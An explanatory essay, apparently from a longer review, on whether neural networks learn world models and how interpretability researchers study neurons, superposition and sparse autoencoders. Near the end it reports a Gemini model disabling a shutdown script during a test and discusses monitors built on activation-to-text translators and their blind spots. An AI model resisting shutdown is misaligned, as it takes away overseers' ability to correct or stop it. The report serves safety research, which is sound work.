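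Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal, such as a line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the far end. The board allows 1,036 of these patterns. For about three quarters of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that responds almost exactly when that pattern, or another one allowing the same move, is present. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps the model predict legal moves because corner squares are almost never legal early in a game.

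Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the board. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the matching trees, but did much worse when they deleted the neurons instead.

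They also switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but in most positions other parts of the network keep the move's probability above that level.

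The network doesn't always need the whole board to work out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the board. By then most empty squares have discs around them, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed the moves it predicted, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rule.

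Whether this counts as understanding Othello depends partly on what one expects an algorithm to look like. A reader of the 2024 report commented that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs on a processor as a long series of local checks, and that if the checks ran in parallel, they would look like unrelated rules. The reader suggested testing whether a short description could generate all the rules. The 1,036 patterns would pass because they follow from one sentence in the rulebook, but the neurons that count moves would fail because they depend on what usually happens in a game. Othello-GPT seems to contain both kinds of rule, somewhat like the language models that do arithmetic by combining rules of thumb.

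### Directions without a coherent map

Othello's rules are the same everywhere on the board, but a model that learns a city has to learn each street separately. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In their data, Manhattan has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each route lists a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east".

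The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes between them. One model trained on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three nearly always chose a legal next turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Linear probes recovered the current intersection from the models' internal numbers more than 90% of the time.

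Legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned a game's world. In one invented game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions. Under Vafa and colleagues' stricter definition, a model recovers a world if it can produce exactly the sequences that the world allows. They prove that a model with perfect next-move predictions meets this definition, but one with nearly perfect predictions can be far from it.

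They therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same final destination, should allow the same continuations, and a model gets a high compression score if it treats them alike. The researchers separately tested whether the model distinguishes routes that lead to different places, since these should allow different continuations. Finally, they added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

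| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about 32% of trips would include one (1 − 0.99³⁸). The share of valid routes fell by 30 points, from 99% to 69%, so nearly every trip with a detour must have failed.

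More data alone doesn't explain why random walks helped. The model trained on routes with traffic was much larger than the first model and had 14 times as much training text, but it handled detours no better. Random walks contain many examples of how to continue from an inefficient position, which drivers taking the shortest route rarely reach.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They gave their program the true intersections, and it added a false street only when no real one could explain a turn. The map from the random-walk model still included streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would need flyovers over other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map. But this model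 also handled detours well, so a model can do that even when its map is incoherent.

The same tests gave opposite results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well and still played nearly perfect games when forced to change moves, while the one trained on championship games failed almost at once. The championship model was trained on fewer than 120,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the style of play.

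### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' paths has learned the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict those paths from the shapes of orbits before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the planets' positions. Its predictions one step ahead explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

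They then tested the network's inductive bias by checking how it filled in unseen cases in small new tasks. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities together make up the state, which determines what a planet does next. The researchers invented 100 tasks whose answers were simple functions of the state and trained a copy of the network on 100 examples of each. A network that had learned Newton's theory should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

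In a more direct test, they trained the network to predict the force on each planet, then used symbolic regression to find a short formula that matched its predictions. For comparison, they did the same with a simple program that received the true state and averaged the answers from the two most similar examples.

| Source of the forces | Formula, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
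| Program given the true state | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² in all five samples |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45]/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Three of the network's formulas don't include distance.

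Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but this goes beyond the evidence. The samples, which they call galaxies, were random selections of 1,000 points from the same test data. When no short formula fits the predictions, the search for one may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample, even if the network always does the same thing.

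The comparison program also had an unfair advantage because it received the planets' masses, which the network did not. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which varied by up to a factor of 10,000. The planet's path barely reveals that mass, because light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The network's new training data did, though, include two moments from each test system.

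Two other results are more convincing. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the planets' masses didn't matter, and the network's predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. The search then returned *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is also wrong.

A small test of three 2025 chatbots (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) had similar results. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although Newton's law of gravity must have appeared many times in their training text. Newer models may do better.

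### From Kepler to Newton by changing the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighboring bins were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues probed the published network and found that its internal numbers for the bins captured their true order only roughly. A circular orbit appeared as four blurry clusters. A network can't compute accurate distances, let alone forces, without accurate positions.

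In a simpler experiment with waves, they found that doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the positions equally accurate, so they replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. With coordinates, small errors grew as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors.

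The new network predicted orbits well, but it still didn't represent the force precisely. That took a limit on how much of the past it could see. For short time steps, Newton's theory needs only two positions:

next = 2 × current − previous − *h*² × *GM* × current/*r*³

Here *h* is the time step, *M* the sun's mass and *G* the gravitational constant. Suppose that *GM* is 1 and *h* is 0.2, as in the experiment, and that a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle.

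Liu and colleagues trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input, then used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity. The table shows how much of the variation in each kind the probes explained.

| Positions visible | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

When the network is given 100 positions, it seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have, but when it is given only two, it has to compute the sun's gravitational pull.

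This is good evidence that the original training setup, and not transformers in general, caused much of the failure. But the sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the network never had to infer it. The evidence also comes from probes, and no interventions showed that the network uses the force it represents. Limiting the network to two positions also gave it part of Newton's theory, that two positions are enough to predict a planet's motion. The network that could see 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about predictions would have chosen the one that resembles Kepler.

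### Four senses of "world model"

Researchers disagree about whether these networks have world models partly because they use the term in four different senses. Networks trained on random Othello games have been tested for all four.

| What "has a world model" means | Test | Result for Othello |
|---|---|---|
| It represents the state of the world and uses it | Probes and interventions | Passes |
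| It allows the same sequences as the world | Longer continuations and detours | Does well |
| It relies on the state in new tasks | Inductive-bias test | Mostly fails |
| It computes the state by the world's own rules | Analysis of neurons | Partly, with many shortcuts |

In the inductive-bias test, Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should predict the same label for each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer of the same design without any training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

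The network had especially poor accuracy in distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves, which makes sense because it was trained only to predict the next move. But when the researchers trained it to predict which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier training. Learning to predict moves had therefore helped with a new question about the board, even though the inductive-bias scores did not reflect this.

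A failure on that test is therefore hard to interpret, because the network may represent the board in a form that brief retraining doesn't reveal. The tests of routes and detours are easier to interpret, since a wrong turn is wrong whatever the network represents. However, they can't show how a network passes them. Interventions come closest to showing that, but only for the task and the kind of change that the researchers tried. The realistic storms and winds that Pangu-Weather produced from invented disturbances are also evidence about behavior, and don't show how the network computes them.

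All these tests also require researchers to know the answer in advance. An astronomer in 1650 with such a network could have probed it for Kepler's ellipses, but would have had little reason to look for a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

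## The cat-and-car neuron: what the units of a large network stand for

Researchers who study Othello-GPT know to look for a board, but nobody has a list of what to look for in a network trained on millions of photographs or much of the web. Many researchers therefore start from the network's parts and ask what each one responds to. The neuron is the obvious part to start with. The best-known obstacle to this plan is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. This neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

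### Why one neuron mattered

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues spent years studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly and followed its connections to see what it was built from. They could often trace how the network assembled a dog's head from eyes, a snout, fur and a tongue, or a car from windows and wheels.

In 2020 the group presented neuron 4e:55 as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A strong connection from this neuron to a later one might carry information about cats, cars or both, so nobody can interpret the circuit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the whole project.

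According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, researchers tested whether neurons like 4e:55 respond to some overlooked property that cats and cars share, and found that they responded only to cats and cars. If the shared property were sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate the neuron too.

The group also published a circuit in which this mixing seemed to take place between two layers. One layer of InceptionV1 had a clear car detector, but it connected to many neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The researchers concluded that the network was storing information about cars in the spare capacity of the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it. They called this superposition.

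The problem looked even worse in language models. In 2023, Anthropic studied a small one in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Three features in two dimensions

To see how a layer could store more features than it has neurons, draw three arrows from the center of a clock face, pointing to 12, 4 and 8. They stand for *cat*, *car* and *snow*, and the layer has only two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position:

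cat = (0, 1)
car = (0.87, −0.5)
snow = (−0.87, −0.5)

If a picture contains several of these things, the layer adds their arrows. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two numbers by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the results.

| In the picture | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
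| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only a cat in the picture, the readings are perfect once the network replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do. With a cat and a car, each appears at half strength, and with all three features, every reading is zero. Adding the extra feature causes this interference. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of pictures, interference is rare, because only about 1% of the pictures with any feature have more than one. If each occurs in half of all pictures, the figure is 57%.

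In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many features into a few numbers. When the features were common, the networks kept only as many as they had numbers. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions, sometimes arranged in triangles and pentagons.

A pentagon holds five features in two dimensions, but mistakes become more serious. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which *dog* and *heart* together look like *apple*. If *apple* lies between the other two on the pentagon, *dog* and *heart* each read 0.19, while *apple*, which is absent, reads 0.62. Large networks have much more room, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016.

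A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out in its title. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores *cat* as (0.7, 0.7) and *car* as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds equally to both because neither feature is aligned with a single neuron, but the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

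### Training a dictionary

If features are directions, a computer can search for them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

representation ≈ *f*₁ × *d*₁ + *f*₂ × *d*₂ + *f*₃ × *d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* says how strongly that feature is present, with zero as the minimum. The researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its internal numbers and train the autoencoder to reduce

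loss = (squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The second term penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Nobody labels the features in advance, so a person or another language model later looks at the texts that activate a feature and tries to name it.

The clock face also shows a weakness of this objective. A picture with a cat and a car gives (0.87, 0.5), an arrow pointing to 2 o'clock. With λ = 0.1, describing it exactly as *cat* plus *car* incurs a penalty of 0.2. Adding a dictionary entry in that direction would reduce the penalty to 0.1. If cats and cars often appear together, training therefore favors an entry for the pair, whether or not the network represents the pair as a unit.

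The first results were still impressive. In Anthropic's small language model, which had 512 neurons, a human rater scored neurons and dictionary features out of 14 for how well an explanation fitted them. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. Sparse autoencoders also found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that were missing from the neurons.

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a deployed model. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, though about two thirds of them never became active. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in response to any question. The public could talk to this version, Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours.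 This intervention showed that the feature affects the model's behavior, but not that the model would have used it in the same way without the boost, or that the other entries in the dictionary were as good.

### Problems with the dictionaries

By 2025, much of the optimism had gone. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 overview, recalls that a feature labeled "God" might also respond to vaguely religious passages or to text with no logical connection to God.

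One reason for doubt was that different runs produced different dictionaries. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B and the same data, changing only the random starting values. The dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. Breiman's Rashomon effect applies to explanations of a model as well as to models. A researcher who finds a feature in one dictionary therefore can't assume it is a basic part of the network.

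A control experiment revealed another problem. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had random parameters and had learned nothing. On the usual automated tests, the resulting features scored similarly to those from trained models. One possible reason is that the features come from the text. Words already form patterns that a sparse dictionary can describe, and a random network may preserve most of those patterns. The researchers accept that some features of trained models reflect learned computation, but no one can identify those features from a good average score.

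The dictionaries also lose information. Researchers measure this by replacing a model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the loss on an ordinary scale, where the damage looks small because even a large cut in computing power raises the loss only slightly. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, training a model like Chinchilla with a tenth of the computing power would raise its loss only from 1.97 to 2.05, or 4%. Nanda replied that such conversions are rough because it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, but he didn't dispute the general point.

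Bushnaq's estimate was for one autoencoder in one layer. Tracing a calculation through the model takes several autoencoders, and their errors can add up. The part they fail to capture may also matter most. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Finally, simpler tools worked as well or better on practical tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal numbers. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from the training data. Probes limited to about 20 dictionary features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, including some with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage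 for the dictionaries.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, because training a probe requires labeled examples of what it should detect. Someone who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model can't train a probe for it, but can still browse an autoencoder's dictionary of features for something suspicious. How much the autoencoders' failures matter therefore depends on whether the main danger is a problem that developers expect or one that nobody has thought of.

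### The V in the cat and the car

Cammarata was pessimistic about the future of interpretability research when he left the field. He returned at the company Goodfire, and in October 2026 he announced that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in modern networks have one main job and that researchers can study them directly, without a dictionary.

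He began with neuron 4e:55. In his account, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he opened the familiar grid of cats and cars and wondered for the first time what single thing the pictures might have in common. Within seconds he saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows toward the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also narrows. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron, and that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces.

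The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars, because anyone who thought the neuron detected only cats and cars would not have expected it. It also contradicts the earlier report that such neurons respond to nothing else. But "V shape" is a broad description, and Cammarata came up with it after looking at the pictures. An October 30 revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. A full explanation would have to include how strongly the neuron responds to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars.

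Cammarata also reinterpreted the car circuit. Superposition requires some later neuron to recover the car signal from the dog neurons, and he says that none does. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure superposition requires. In his view, the car detector's connections to dog neurons were ordinary generalization. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share, so it may be useful for a car detector to connect to a neuron that people had labeled "dog".

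He calls the more general pattern recursive generalization. As training proceeds, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who sees only the end of training, what the neuron detects can look like a mixture of unrelated things. Another neuron, in a large language model, responded to "pr", some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

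The two explanations predict different things about small networks. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, smaller ones should mix more unrelated things in their neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found understandable neurons in all of them. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, where the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. Changing the original network's design, but not its size or training data, raised the share of last-layer neurons that made sense from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

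This is his strongest evidence, because it shows that the disorder in InceptionV1 was at least partly a fault of its design. But recognizing objects in photographs is a much narrower task than predicting text. The last layer of an image classifier also feeds into categories that people named, which makes its neurons more likely than most to match human concepts.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in this kind of network can have positive or negative values, which may mean different things, so the audit counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable.

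The two figures come from different tests. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron and then use the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The predictions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. The 2026 audit tested whether the things that activate a pole belong together, which is a much easier standard.

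A hypothetical neuron might have a value of 10 on one token in 1,000, always in a passage about the *Titanic*, a value of 1 on 20% of all tokens, for no obvious reason, and 0 on the rest. All its strong responses are about the *Titanic*, so it has one main function. But the explanation "*Titanic*" accounts for only about 37% of the variation in its values across ordinary text, because weak responses are so much more common. The neuron would pass a test based on its strongest responses but fail one that requires the explanation to account for more than 50% of the variation.

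Cammarata says his percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what is regarded as a single thing. A real *Titanic* neuron in the audit also responded weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. When he counts only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures.

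A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points. Because the network is the same, the change from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a looser standard, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. Repeating the 2023 test with a modern model writing the explanations would be a good way to find out.

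### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata answers that a neuron with two or three grouped meanings should count as one neuron, because the network treats the meanings as similar. He thinks calling a neuron polysemantic mostly means that the observer hasn't yet found a good explanation for it.

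That reply is hard to test because almost any two things have something in common, and a determined observer with a capable language model can usually find it. The reply becomes testable when the explanation predicts something new, as the V shape did with the pool table. How a neuron developed during training can also count as evidence, since Cammarata could see each step in the case of "do it yourself".

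Nanda also worries that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee that they have found everything. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active, and the combination could be part of a dangerous plan. The audit leaves many places where this could happen. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2% to 4% of its poles is between 66,000 and 131,000. According to Head Topics, Nanda also said that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

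Cammarata agrees that circuits matter, and thinks the work gets easier as it proceeds because each explained neuron limits what its neighbors could be doing, as in a crossword. He also suggests, though he calls this highly speculative, that understanding a whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, which may consist of many smaller parts that no one has names for. So far researchers have come close to understanding a whole network only with tiny ones, such as those that do modular addition.

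### Keeping a few neurons and removing the rest

Other researchers have tested neurons by intervening on them, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether two meanings are related. In November 2026 Goodfire released a technical paper by Curt Tigges and colleagues to accompany the essay. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a language model, set the others to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%.

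*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the largest needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction therefore means examining more neurons in a larger model, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

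A 2.9% rise is also more serious than it sounds. If the Chinchilla formula applied, it would correspond to losing more than 80% of the computing power used in training. Critics used this kind of conversion against sparse autoencoders, and neurons should be held to the same standard. In any case, the test measures how many neurons a model needs, not whether each neuron has one meaning.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons that do a particular job. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model follow *an* with a word that starts with a vowel.

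They first removed the six neurons, which greatly changed the model's predictions after *an*. The median KL divergence was 4.99. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are identical. They then kept the six, along with four neurons that are always active, and removed the other roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. If the logarithms are natural, the first figure means that the words the model had expected became less probable by a typical factor of about 150, and the second by a factor of about 1.05.

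This is unusually clear evidence that a few neurons can carry out a behavior in a large model. The study also cites work that found that 28 neurons in a single layer of the same model perform base-10 addition. But using *an* before a vowel is one of the simplest rules of English, and a method that searches for small groups will miss any behavior that depends on thousands of neurons.

Neurons also compare better with dictionaries than many people expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's behavior takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what a layer of neurons does to its input. Many transcoder features were close copies of individual neurons. For these features, the neuron's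 activity predicted whether its copy was active with a median AUC of at least 0.977. Some of what researchers discovered with dictionaries may therefore have already been visible in the neurons.

Superposition could still occur in another part of the network. In a transformer, every token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the stream has a greater need for compression. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, all of which write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap. The Golden Gate Bridge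 feature came from the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's neurons can be free of superposition while researchers still need a dictionary, or something better, to read the information that passes between them.

### From complete explanations to useful ones

While this argument continues, the largest interpretability teams no longer make a complete explanation their main goal. Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models and now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind described a more pragmatic program, in which researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, measure progress on a task with a checkable answer, and use complicated methods only after simple ones have failed.

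That year, for example, DeepMind researchers investigated why a Gemini model had sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down during a test. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed to be trying to finish its assigned task, though its behavior had looked like an instinct for self-preservation. When they changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. They explained this one behavior well without examining any neurons, but they relied on the model writing down its reasoning, and newer models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so.

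Other researchers train language models to translate a model's internal activity into text. Alexander Pan and colleagues described a version of this in 2024. They copy some of one model's internal numbers into a second language model, in place of ordinary words, and ask the second model a question about them, such as what kind of person the first model is pretending to be. They train the second model on questions whose answers they already know. They can then ask new questions in plain English, without deciding in advance which neurons or features to examine.

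These translators have the same weakness as a powerful probe. If the copied numbers show that a conversation is about a bank robbery, the translator can guess that the model is thinking about crime, even if the model hasn't used that idea. A fluent answer may also sound more certain than the evidence allows, and checking it still requires an intervention.

Anthropic has nevertheless moved in this direction. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in a priorities update that its interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved hard, but turning internal activity into text was working well enough for the company to build monitors on it, and it already runs these on models in use. The team doesn't yet trust these tools as a main line of defense. It can test them on misbehavior it knows about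 or has deliberately trained into a model, but those tests may not show whether the tools would recognize a new kind of misbehavior.
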